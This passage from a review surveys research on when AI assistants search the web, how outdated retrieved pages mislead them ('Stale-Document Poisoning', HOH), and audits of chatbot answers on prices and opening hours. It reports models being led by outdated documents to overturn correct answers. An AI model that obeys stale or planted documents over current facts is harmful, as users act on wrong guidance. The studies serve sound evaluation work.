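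Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a similar calculation to decide when an agent should ask its user a question, weighing the expected gain against the effort of answering. In four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, their method roughly matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. It didn't need a separate threshold for each task, which would be useful for an assistant that gets questions about both ropeways and cafés.

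### "Look It Up"

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) measured what searching adds for two small commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model could search at most twice per question.

The first set had 783 questions about stable facts, such as who ran a company in 2021. Kale asked each one with search off and again with search on. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 52% to 85%, and Haiku's from 41% to 75%.

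For the second set, Kale rewrote 288 of the questions to ask about the present ("Who is the current CEO?") and kept only those whose answers had changed since both models' training cutoffs, so any remembered answer would be wrong. With search on, GPT-5-mini got 68% right and Haiku 61%, although Kale had checked that a simple Google search gave each answer in the first one or two results.

GPT-5-mini didn't search for 36 of the changed facts and Haiku didn't search for 26, and they got all of these wrong. But GPT-5-mini made about 91 errors in total and Haiku about 113, so most errors came after a search. Kale blames poorly worded queries. The study didn't examine what the searches returned, however, so the models may also have found good pages and misused them.

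A search can also fail because the assistant answers from memory without opening any of the results. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested the open model Gemma 4 31B on 50 outdated claims about sport. When given a list of search results, the model endorsed 14 of the claims, each time without opening a page. It endorsed none when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia page directly into its input.

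Kale also asked the models to state their confidence on the stable set. With search on, expected calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Haiku. Kale concludes that searching made the models overconfident, but overconfidence alone can't explain GPT-5-mini's 0.27. It got 85% of these questions right, so claiming certainty every time would have produced an error of only 0.15. Either some of its answers were underconfident or the calibration figures cover a different set of answers. Either way, a model's confidence after a search is a poor estimate of q, and an assistant shouldn't drop a warning just because it has searched.

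Kale simulated an assistant that searches only when its stated confidence is low. This did better than searching at random, and accuracy was highest when the assistant searched for some questions rather than all of them. But the simulation used only stable facts, and confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer has since changed.

### What has improved in 2026

Newer models almost always search when a question is plainly about recent events. Braintrust gave four models 1,329 news questions in August 2026. Across all tests with search available, the models answered without searching in 0.95% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for nearly all of those. In Kale's test nine months earlier, the share was 12.5% for GPT-5-mini and 9% for Haiku.

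Accuracy also seems to have improved. With their built-in search tools, GPT-5.6 Terra got 81% of the news questions right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 79%. Some of the questions were much harder than looking up a closing time. One required subtracting the number of defendants in a trial from the number of soldiers in a parade. But the questions and models differ from Kale's, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from better searching.

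Braintrust's results also show accuracy falling on newer events without search but staying fairly steady with it. Without search, GPT-5.6 Terra got 64% right on events from May 2025 but only 34% on events from December 2025. With search, its monthly accuracy stayed between 77% and 94%, so searching helped most with the newest events.

The questions came from *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which reports that Gemini 3 Pro, without searching, answered 74.3% of FreshQA's questions but only 20.5% of LiveNewsBench's. Many of FreshQA's answers are evidently now in the training data, so a high score on it no longer shows that a model looks things up when it should.

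More searching doesn't necessarily lead to a correct answer when a question is hard. GPT-5.6 Terra got 90% right when it searched once with its built-in tool and 26% when it searched five or more times, while its average time rose from 9 to 44 seconds. Hard questions cause both extra searches and wrong answers, so this doesn't prove that the later searches did harm. Still, an assistant that hasn't found a closing time after three or four attempts should probably change its approach or refer the user to the business.

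### When nothing in the question suggests a change

Questions about news and questions with the word "current" clearly call for a search. To test how much such wording matters, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial products 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news from November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs as far as they knew. GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions but only 1% of the general-knowledge questions. When a news question contained a time cue such as a year or "recent", both models searched 98% to 99% of the time. Without a cue, GPT-5 mini searched 82% of the time and Grok 77%.

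Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, and on 2% of those without a time cue. When it didn't search, it usually chose "not enough information". It seems to have detected that it lacked the answer but not searched for it, although it may simply tend to abstain. Mistral and some of the other models, but not GPT-5 mini, had instructions to search only for current or obscure information, so the differences between products are partly due to the test.

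The problem is worse when the outdated fact doesn't appear in the question. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for an itinerary in Normandy. Gemini recommended the Bayeux Tapestry Museum without checking whether it was open. When the researchers asked about the museum directly, Gemini found that it is closed until October 2027.

The main test used deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026. A direct question might be whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March, was alive. The matching indirect question was which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword. The researchers kept an indirect question only if the model had recommended the person in all three of its answers without search. A later answer that left the person out was therefore good evidence that the model had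 found the change.

Eight leading models nearly always found a death when asked directly and given plenty of time to reason. With their makers' search tools, the median drop in accuracy from direct to indirect questions about deaths was 27.5 percentage points at high reasoning effort and 40.5 at low effort. The drops were smaller for departures from office, at 15.0 and 18.7 points, perhaps because models expect officeholders to change.

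When models failed questions about deaths, it was usually because they hadn't searched for the answer. In a common test setup, the models received the date, their training cutoff and an instruction to search before answering time-sensitive questions. Yet in 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least 75% of the failures on these questions involved no search or only unrelated searches. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search on 68% of the questions about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort, but it was right almost 80% of the time when it searched at least twice. Extra reasoning helped mainly because it led models to check. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 94.5%, and in a related comparison it ran a median of 16 searches per question at high effort.

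Every question in the test involves a real change, and the test doesn't penalize checking, so a model that checked everything would get the best score. An assistant that did the same with ordinary requests would often find that nothing had changed. Phukan and colleagues therefore suggest weighing how likely an assumption is to be outdated against how much the answer depends on it, much as the decision rule does. Most museums are open, so p is fairly high, but a traveller who crosses Normandy to find one closed can lose half a day.

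### Searching when it doesn't help

Products differ greatly in how readily they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

The researchers then reran each model with search turned off on the prompts where it had searched. On a five-point scale of factual accuracy, searching had raised GPT-5.3-chat's average from 2.81 to 3.50, but Claude's was slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41). GPT-5.3-chat may have searched mainly on the prompts where searching helped most. The researchers didn't test whether searching would have improved its answers to the other 860 prompts, so it's unclear whether it searched often enough.

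*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also tested this, by making models search on every question. The models had to describe 500 people, organisations and other subjects taken from real chats. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it decided for itself. If it had known in advance which searches would help, it would have scored 0.94. That figure is too optimistic as a target, because it takes the better of two scores for each question, and some of the differences between them are probably random.

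The average includes searches that made answers worse. Searching lowered the score of the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 48 of the 150 cases where it already had a good answer, and raised it in 154 of the 350 where its answer was poor or middling. Kale found a smaller risk on stable facts, where Haiku changed 26 of 244 right answers to wrong ones after searching. Wu and colleagues didn't choose the subjects in their test for being time-sensitive, and remembered answers about closing times would presumably be good less often.

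Searching can also make a model less likely to say that a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine mostly older models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable as asked. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Search also about doubled the computation used per correct response.

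Among the unanswerable questions, the largest drop was for those missing a necessary detail, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. Similarly, an assistant that finds a timetable for a ropeway may stop checking whether the user meant that ropeway.

### How products decide

In most products, the model decides whether to search. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a model with the search tool can make this decision based on the content of the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* states that ChatGPT users can also select search themselves when it is available. Anthropic's developer page, *web search tool*, lists cases in which Claude answers without searching, including established facts, creative writing and greetings. Developers can encourage or discourage searching through the system prompt, the hidden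 instructions a model receives before the user's message, and can limit the number of searches per turn.

Amani and colleagues tested the effect of such instructions by giving OpenAI's models each other's system prompts. They used unofficial copies, so the wording may differ from OpenAI's, but the experiment still shows how much such instructions can affect searching. o4-mini searched on 634 of the 1,000 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own and 169 with o4-mini's. Switching models changed these counts more than switching instructions did.

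None of this documentation explains how a model estimates whether its answer is out of date, how heavily it weighs the harm from an error, or whether a service searches less when it is busy. Users may not know that the model has decided whether to search.

### ChatGPT and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." *Wired* said such errors were expected because the models' training data ended before the event, in September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used.

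Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). On 5 January, two days after the attack, its researchers gave ChatGPT the same prompt, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, and a model limited only by its training data would have been wrong both times. The Tow Center therefore blames inconsistent decisions about when to search.

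That is the most plausible explanation, although it rests on one ChatGPT answer from each date. OpenAI could have adjusted the product after the first reports, and much more news coverage was available by the second test. Old training data was still part of the cause, since it supplied the wrong answer when ChatGPT didn't use current news. A company can't keep training data up to the hour, but it can make its assistant search when a user asks about a president's capture.

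AI companies don't disclose how they choose which questions to send to search, as CJR points out. In a rare disclosure, a spokesperson for Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, told *Wired* that its system had flagged a question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it. Users can't detect or correct such a decision.

Perplexity's answer also shows that giving a date is not always enough. It correctly stated that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", but it also suggested that reports of his capture came from misinformation. A user who believed that would have had less reason to check the news.

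### What Anthropic's system prompts show

Anthropic publishes only some of the system prompts for its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the pages for current models show one version, used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on use other versions, which Anthropic doesn't publish there. The published prompts are therefore good evidence of what Claude should do when it can't search, but not of how it decides whether to search when it can.

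Anthropic's Korean-language page *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) includes the English text of the model's system prompt, dated 1 September 2026. The prompt gives the end of June 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge and has a slot for the current date. It instructs Claude to answer questions about current facts, such as who holds an office, with its latest information, note that this may be outdated and point the user to web search.

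The prompt also covers cases like the capture of Maduro. If a user mentions an event after June 2026 that Claude can't verify without searching, Claude should neither confirm nor deny it. If a user asks about Claude's costs or message limits, Claude should say it doesn't know and direct them to Anthropic's support site. Not answering from memory makes sense here because Anthropic can change its prices at any time.

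Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, quotes an earlier official prompt, from April 2026, that tells the assistant to try filling in missing information with an available tool before asking the user, and to prefer this to having the user look it up. The arithmetic above supports that order because the assistant can usually check faster. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 also stated who the US president was, because the model might otherwise have denied it. Anthropic removed that line from the prompt for the next version, which had newer training data.

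Willison also quotes a passage on US export controls from the Opus 5 prompt. Under these instructions, Claude should check for newer information when it can search and otherwise suggest Anthropic's website. This is the clearest published example of putting a look-up before a referral, but it applies to only one topic.

Willison reports that Claude, when asked, described instructions for web search and citations that aren't in the published prompt. Anthropic's own page confirms that unpublished versions exist, but a model's description of its instructions isn't reliable evidence of what they contain.

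### Always search, or search selectively?

The case for always searching is that failing to search can cause serious harm, and models are poor at recognizing when they need to search. A 12-second wait matters far less than having to descend Mount Misen in the dark, and *BlindToChange* shows that even strong models overlook changes they could easily find. Searching every time would also have prevented ChatGPT from dismissing a major news event without checking.

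Searching only when needed saves time and money and avoids some bad pages. In Braintrust's test, an answer with built-in search cost an average of $0.047 for GPT-5.6 Terra and $0.115 for Claude Sonnet 5, including the model's own computation. Any search can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, sometimes from an outdated page.

The rule "always search" also doesn't specify which facts to verify, so a designer still has to decide. An assistant that runs one search for "best sights in Normandy" has followed the rule, but it may not have checked whether a museum it recommends is open. Checking every assumption behind an itinerary could take dozens of searches, and each closed attraction needs a replacement that the assistant must check as well.

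Suppose the assistant can't tell whether a single question about the café is volatile, with p = 0.43, or stable, with p = 0.98. Let q be 0.95 and the search take 12 seconds. If the question is volatile, searching saves 5 minutes on average. If it is stable, searching loses half a minute, mostly because of the risk of a bad page. Under the rule, the assistant should therefore search whenever the question has more than about a 9% chance of being volatile.

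An assistant should search by default for opening hours, prices and stock, and skip the search only when it has good reason to think the answer is stable. A classifier such as EG-E5 could make this decision with little compute, if its developer set it to treat doubtful questions as volatile. Companies may still search less than users want, because the company pays for each search while the user bears most of the loss from a wrong answer.

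## Whether a retrieved source still holds

When an assistant looks up a fact, its answer depends on the age of the page it finds rather than the age of its training data. If an assistant had searched for the Miyajima ropeway's hours and opened the 2013 climbing guide, it could have given the couple the same 17:30, but with an official source. That error would have been harder to notice, because people have more reason to trust an answer with a source and a search can also make the model overconfident.

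Three dates matter for any retrieved statement. The guide gives the ropeway's hours as of 31 March 2013, roughly when they were written down. An assistant might fetch the guide on 29 July 2026. On some day between the two, the 17:30 departure stopped applying, which ended the statement's validity period (the span of time during which a statement in a source applies). Whether the answer is right depends on this period, but a page often can't include the end date. In 2013, probably nobody knew when the timetable would next change.

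The date a page was written helps in judging whether it still holds, but the newest page isn't always right for today. If a café announces in November that it will close at 16:00 from January, its newest page gives the wrong hours for December, while an older page may give the right ones. A "last modified" date is weaker evidence, since a café can update its menu and leave old hours beside it. The fetch date shows only that the page had this content on that day.

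### When an old document overturns a right answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested how a model that can give the current answer responds after it is shown an outdated document. They collected 317 reversals of official guidance: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Each had a current answer and an outdated one, both from official sources that carried a date.

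The researchers asked each question first without a document, then with a short statement of the old recommendation and its year. They called an answer "poisoned" if the model answered correctly without the statement but not with it. The table gives the results for two small open models on the medical questions.

| Instruction given with the outdated document | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
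| None | 30% | 37% |
| Follow the document if it conflicts with prior knowledge | 66% | 75% |

When the researchers instead supplied the current document with the same instruction, the models followed it in 97 to 100% of trials. The models could evidently use a document, but they were poor at judging whether it still applied.

The higher figures in the second row partly measure how well the models follow instructions, since the researchers had told them to prefer the document. They still matter in practice, because developers often give similar instructions to stop a model from inventing answers. The 30% and 37% are more worrying, although each is based on only about 50 questions.

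Larger models were no safer. With the instruction, outdated documents overturned 91% of the correct medical answers from Llama 3.1 70B and 74 of the 83 from GPT-5.5.

Recognising outdated documents was not enough to prevent errors either. In a separate prompt, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents "superseded", yet it still failed 35 of 53 questions when told to follow those labels. The labels were not very accurate, since it also applied "superseded" to 39 of the 87 current documents.

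### How far this applies to shop hours

The percentages don't apply directly to other subjects. When models were told to follow the document, the share of right answers that outdated documents overturned ranged from 17% for one model on software to 91% for the same model on medicine. Of the four subjects, platform policy is probably the closest to shop hours, because businesses write such rules themselves and can change them at short notice. On the policy questions, without that instruction, outdated documents overturned 15% of Llama's right answers and 41% of Qwen's.

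The test also counts only questions that the model could answer correctly on its own. A model seldom knows a small café's current hours, so it would usually repeat whatever an outdated page says. Official bodies tend to publish a dated replacement when they reverse their guidance, while a café may change the sign on its door and leave its old hours on directory sites. Outdated pages may therefore mislead assistants more often about shop hours than about medicine, but this study can't show how often.

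### Dates compared with a stated end

Ahmed and colleagues then took 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old guidance had ended. For each reversal, they gave four models the old document twice, changing only the date of the question. The document still applied on the earlier date but not on the later one. A model that handled both correctly would switch from the old answer to the new one.

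When the prompt gave only dates, Qwen2.5 72B made 6 of the 50 switches and Llama 3.1 70B made 7. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen made all 50. Llama made 47 when the end date was in a sentence and 50 when it was in a table. The two small models improved much less.

Ahmed and colleagues correctly conclude that models do not reliably infer from ordinary dates whether a document still applies, but no reader could do so from dates alone. If a document is from 2015 and a question is from 2025, a model can't tell whether the guidance changed in between unless it already knows about the change. The test is better evidence that large models can use an end date when they have one. The researchers also found that the models used some of the same internal components for ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, which suggests that they were mostly checking whether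 one date came after another.

A developer can apply this by working out the validity period before the model reads the page, although finding the end date is difficult. The model can use "This timetable applied until 30 November 2026, and today is 5 December" much more easily than two dates in a page header.

Dates can still help when the model knows something about the period. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked about past facts, such as who was president on a given day in 2007, and supplied a passage about the present. GPT-4o took its answer from the wrong passage 14.6% of the time. When they removed the dates from the passage, the rate rose to 39.6%. An assistant should therefore keep a page's date with any text it extracts, even though the date can't settle whether the text still applies.

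### Old and new pages in the same search

A search often returns both current and outdated pages. To study this, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (*HOH*, 2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia and built 96,124 questions whose answers had changed. They gave the models the current date and each passage's last-modified date, and told them to prefer the newest information.

Given the current passage and one irrelevant passage, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions correctly and gave a wrong or misleading answer to 4%. When an outdated passage replaced the irrelevant one, it answered 83% correctly and gave a wrong or misleading answer to 10%. Raising the number of irrelevant passages from one to six changed the original figures by less than one percentage point each. When a search returned only outdated passages, the models gave more wrong answers than when it returned nothing useful, because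 they were less likely to answer that they didn't know.

The order of the passages also mattered, but the better order depended on the model. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 70B did better when the newer one came first, getting 90% right instead of 75%. Qwen2.5 7B did better when the older one came first, getting 70% right instead of 42%. A developer would have to test each model separately.

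A search engine can try to keep old pages away from the model by ranking newer ones higher. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, this cut the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five from 88% to 50%, but it also cut the share with the right document from 87% to 70%. Their outdated documents were earlier versions of the same articles, and they acknowledge that old information on the real web is more varied.

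Ahmed and colleagues tested a similar method with one current and two outdated documents for each question. Their ranking score weighted relevance and recency equally and added a small bonus for wording that marks a replacement. When the dates were accurate, the method reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but the rate was still between 53% and 61%. When dates were missing, the effect ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of about 1. When the dates were wrong, the method never selected the current document.

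The gain may have been small because the scoring based recency on a document's year relative to the whole collection. If the collection covered 20 years, a document two years newer than another would gain only 0.05 points, which a slightly closer match in wording could cancel. Ranking by month or day would suit opening hours better, but in December it would still favour the café's January announcement.

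### When the facts change during a task

A source can also go out of date between the look-up and the moment the user acts. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,237 tasks set in simulations of six real cities, such as arranging a dinner for three people or planning a journey with a deadline. Of these, 149 have a matched version in which conditions change while the assistant works. In one, the chosen restaurant becomes unavailable and another extends its hours.

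Nine models completed an average of 19.1% of the 149 tasks when nothing changed. The average fell to 5.7% when relevant conditions changed, and to 4.0% when unrelated events also occurred.

The models made between 72% and 95% of their queries in the first third of the simulated time. In about a third of the runs where a model had looked up a fact before it changed, the model never looked it up again. Using a language model to assign one main cause to each failure, the researchers attributed 79.4% of failures in the changing world to not monitoring for changes.

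In further tests, three models succeeded an average of 21.9% of the time when nothing changed, 16.3% when they were told about every relevant change, and 7.2% when they had to discover the changes themselves. Failure to discover changes therefore accounts for about 9 of the nearly 15 points lost, and poor use of the new information accounts for the rest. Across all nine models, even when a model had observed every relevant change, only about 40% of runs ended in a correct decision.

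Zhou and colleagues designed each changing task to make the original solution stop working, so the 70% is not an estimate of how often plans fail in ordinary use. The tasks were also hard. Even the best model completed only 26% of the matched tasks in which nothing changed. But the same problem could affect any assistant that plans an evening in the morning and doesn't check again before the user leaves.

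### When to fetch an answer again

The same problem arises in a long conversation. If a user asks about the ropeway at breakfast and again at 15:00, the assistant has to decide whether to reuse the morning's answer.

Suppose again that a fact lasts T on average and is equally likely to change at any moment. If the assistant fetched it a short time g ago, the chance that it has since changed is about g/T. Reusing it costs the user (g/T) × L on average, where L is the loss from a wrong answer. A new look-up that costs k is worthwhile when this is larger than k, so the assistant should fetch the fact again once

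g > T × k/L

The table uses a 12-second look-up and invented values for T and L. It assumes that a new look-up would find any change.

| Fact | Average duration T | Loss from a wrong answer L | Fetch again after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets left for a concert | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Whether the ropeway is running | 10 hours | 100 minutes | 1 minute |
| Ropeway timetable | 1 year | 100 minutes | 18 hours |
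| Café's closing time | 6 months | 10 minutes | 4 days |
| Museum's address | 20 years | 30 minutes | 7 weeks |

The ropeway's timetable and its service status need different expiry times. At 15:00 the assistant can reuse the timetable it retrieved that morning, but it should check again whether the ropeway is running. A single expiry time, like the one hour that PACE allows for volatile answers, would be too long for the service status and shorter than necessary for the timetable.

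Some events call for a new look-up, however recent the last one was. The user may ask about a different day or branch, or report that the door is locked. The assistant may be about to buy a ticket, which is harder to undo than giving an answer. The period a source says it covers may also have ended, as when "today's hours" are still in the conversation after midnight.

To judge whether a retrieved source still holds, the assistant has to keep the fetch time with each result and know the current time. If it receives only today's date, it can't distinguish a result fetched ten minutes ago from one fetched ten hours ago.

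### What structured sources state

A structured source can have fields that show when its information applies. Google's maps data, for example, has one field for a business's regular hours and another for its current hours. According to Google's developer reference *Places API (New) . places*, the current hours cover seven days including today and mark any days with exceptional hours, such as Christmas. An assistant should use the current hours to answer a question about tomorrow. For a date next month, it has only the regular hours, so it should mention any public holiday on that date.

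Other fields prevent confusion between services at the same address. Google's *Help users discover more with new Places API updates* gives the example of a pharmacy that closes earlier than the shop around it. Apple's *Opening Hours by Day* tells people recording a post office's details to keep its retail hours separate from its lobby hours and passport appointments.

Missing opening hours don't always mean that a place is closed. In Google's data, an empty list of opening periods means that a place is never open, for instance because of renovations, but an absent list doesn't mean that. Apple's listings leave out the hours of places that open only by appointment, so an assistant that reads missing hours as "closed" would be wrong about those places.

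A schedule for the next seven days also doesn't prove that anyone has checked it recently. Google's reference includes an update time for petrol prices and electric-car charger availability, but not for current opening hours. Google does sometimes warn its own users, though. *Google Hours*, a help page from the listings-management company Yext, explains that if a business hasn't set its holiday hours, orange text can appear suggesting that the hours may be wrong that day. This warning is well targeted because it appears only when there is a particular reason for doubt.

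Businesses can put similar fields in their own web pages using schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling facts so that software can read them. The *specialOpeningHoursSpecification* property lists special hours that override the general ones. In July 2026, only 1,000 to 10,000 domains in Google's web index used it, so on most websites a lack of special hours is no evidence that a shop keeps its usual hours on a holiday.

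For prices, the vocabulary has fields for when an offer starts and ends. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s New Merchant Listing Structured Data Improves SEO* quotes Google's guidance that a listing may not appear in search results after its end date. An end date is more useful for rejecting a price than for confirming one. A price "valid until 31 December" has expired by 1 January, but the shop could raise it or sell out on 20 December.

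According to Google's *Expiration date [expiration_date]*, most products that shops submit to its shopping service expire 30 days after the last refresh, or sooner if the shop gives an earlier date. This removes abandoned listings, but a price that changes daily can be out of date long before its listing expires.

Some pages load their prices by running a script. Google's *Merchant listing (Product, Offer) structured data* warns that product data generated this way can make Google's shopping crawls less frequent and less reliable. Automated readers can't see some of these prices at all.

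### What to do when sources disagree

Suppose the assistant finds several closing times for the same place. It can work through the conflict in this order:

1. Check that the sources describe the same branch, service and day. The ropeway's 16:00 and 16:30, for example, don't conflict, because only the second is the time of the last ride down.
2. Discard any statement whose validity period excludes the day in question. This removes the café's January hours from an answer about December, even though they are on its newest page.
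3. Apply exceptions before general rules. In the software of Woosmap, which handles opening hours for shops, a temporary closure takes priority over special hours for the same date, and special hours should in turn override the regular ones.
4. Prefer the source closest to the business, unless it is clearly older than the alternative. Google takes reports of temporary closures from governments and from businesses themselves, so a maps listing may show a closure that the business's own website doesn't mention.
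5. Count copies as one source. Five directories with the same hours may all have taken them from one old listing.
6. If the conflict remains and an error would matter, look for another live source or refer the user to the business.

The assistant should also include the model's remembered answer in this comparison, as an undated source no newer than the training cutoff. If that answer disagrees with a page from last week, the assistant should usually trust the page. If it disagrees with a page from 2013, the assistant should look for another source, because the page may be out of date.

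For the ropeway, the procedure clearly favors the operator's live page, which shows 16:30 for today, over the 2013 guide's 17:30 and the undated tourism listing's 17:00. The assistant can say, "The operator's website shows the last ride down at 16:30 today. Some older pages give later times." The second sentence is worth including because the user may have seen one of those pages.

When the procedure doesn't settle the conflict, the assistant should say so and give both answers. For the café, it might say, "The café's website gives 18:00, but its maps listing gives 17:00, and I can't tell which is newer. I'd suggest arriving before 17:00 or ringing first." It should base its advice on the answer that does less harm if wrong, which means the earlier closing time, the later opening time or the higher price.

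## How deployed assistants handle opening hours, prices and availability

Most published tests of assistants' answers about shops, prices and opening hours come from companies that sell something related, usually advice on how to appear in AI answers, and so have a commercial reason to find errors. Independent testers have mostly chosen other subjects. Which?, the British consumer organisation, tested AI tools on topics such as flight refunds and travel insurance.

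For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. The chatbots were often accurate, but they sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Either fault can produce a wrong closing time, but the questions covered subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, so the results don't show how common these faults are in answers about shops.

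### Prices that the seller doesn't show

BeSeenByAI sells services to companies that want assistants to cite their websites. In 2026 it examined 1,101 pricing pages and found that 32.8% showed no price to an automated reader, according to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026). About four in ten of those companies left the price out on purpose, because it depended on usage or a call with sales staff. The rest left it out by accident. Usually the page had no usable price in it, but in about 13% of cases a script loaded the price after the page opened.

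The researchers then took 136 websites with no price anywhere and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search on, how much each company charged. The assistants stated a price in 78.5% of their replies, compared with 96.7% for 50 pages that did show a price. The missing price therefore had a modest effect, raising the share of replies that withheld a figure from about one in thirty to about one in five.

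A price that an assistant gives can be right even when the company's site lists none, because a reseller may publish it or a customer may have posted a quote on a review site. But it could equally be last year's price or one the assistant invented.

The researchers compared the assistants with one another to find errors. The assistants gave different numbers on 39.2% of the sites where a comparison was possible, and the researchers checked all 38 cases by hand.

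| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The prices were for different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| At least one price was wrong for the right company | 10 |
| At least one price belonged to another company with the same name | 6 |
| The prices were effectively the same | 4 |
| The researchers had made a data error | 1 |

Only 16 of the 38 disagreements involved a clear mistake about the price or the company. Those 16 are about one in six of the roughly 97 sites the researchers could compare. The largest group of disagreements resembles the problem of an unstated place, because a monthly price and a yearly price can both be right. An assistant can avoid this confusion by naming the plan and the billing period.

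This check misses errors that the assistants share. If all three copied the same outdated price from a review site, they agreed and nobody checked the price. The test therefore can't show how many of the stated prices were right. The assistants disagreed about one-sixth as often where a price was clearly visible, which suggests that readable prices help, but BeSeenByAI ran the test only once.

Another company, Siteline, tested a Claude agent on 100 business software products. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Agents Are Failing To Read B2B Pricing, Study Warns*, the agent often turned to third-party sites when it couldn't reach the official site or read the prices there. The trade site PPC Land reports that the agent couldn't open the pricing pages for Braze, a marketing platform, on any run. It instead used an article published by Braze, which took its figures from two third-party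 sites. An audit that counts citations would record those figures as Braze's own information.

A link to an official pricing page can mislead in the same way. Growth Unhinged found that assistants cited the pricing page of Personio, a software company, more often than most companies' pages, although Personio's page lists plans without prices. A user who sees that link beside a price might reasonably assume the price came from the page.

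### Prices that anyone can check

Product.ai, a startup that checks claims about products, tested the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity in September 2026. It asked each version 220 shopping questions about goods such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen, repeated each question five times, and collected 8,794 replies. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that 86% of the questions produced a repeatable factual conflict. Cawley (2026), in the Tech.co article *Study*, turned this into a headline that AI shopping assistants are wrong 86% of the time.

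Most questions can show a conflict even when most answers are correct, because each question had about 40 replies and any contradiction in an easily checked detail counted as a conflict. If each of the eight versions independently gives the right price 85% of the time, all eight will be right on only 27% of questions, and the other 73% will show a conflict.

Product.ai could check 913 prices, and 85% of them matched the current listed price. For ordinary goods, this figure is much more useful than the conflict rate.

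The wrong prices were off by a median of $300. Cawley quotes the researchers as finding "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong". Ordinary price changes would also produce many small errors, so some of the wrong answers were probably for a different version of the product, such as a larger mattress or a laptop with more storage. A sale that had ended could also explain some of them. If these explanations are right, an assistant should name the exact model as well as the date of the price.

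Rates of "costly errors" ranged from 14% for paid Perplexity to 56% for free Gemini, with paid ChatGPT at 17%. These rates probably don't measure the share of prices that were wrong, since only 15% of the checked prices were. Neither article defines a costly error or reports whether the assistants searched the web.

An accurate price can also be higher than the user needs to pay. Productrise, which tracks how products appear in Google, compared listings in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, with ordinary search results during August 2026. When the same product appeared in both on the same day, its price averaged 21.6% higher in AI Mode, PPC Land reports. The higher prices may have been real offers from more expensive shops. Naming the shop with the price would show the user that another shop might charge less.

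There is much less evidence on stock availability. Digital Today's comparison of shopping assistants noted that prices and stock status "were not always fully up to date", but none of the audits above counted how often an assistant sent someone to a shop that had sold out of an item.

### Opening hours and closures

In 2025, SEO Travel, a British travel marketing agency, asked ChatGPT to plan two-day trips to ten popular cities. According to Travel News' *AI-generated itineraries lead travellers astray*, 52% of the itineraries included a visit outside opening hours, and one in four included a place that had closed permanently or temporarily. One itinerary recommended breakfast at 8:00 in a Tokyo café that opens at noon.

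The article doesn't give the number of itineraries the agency collected, but it must have been more than one per city, since ten itineraries can't produce a figure of 52%. The article also doesn't report whether search was on, how the agency checked the hours, or whether ChatGPT advised travellers to confirm them. Such advice would have made the harm smaller than the figure suggests.

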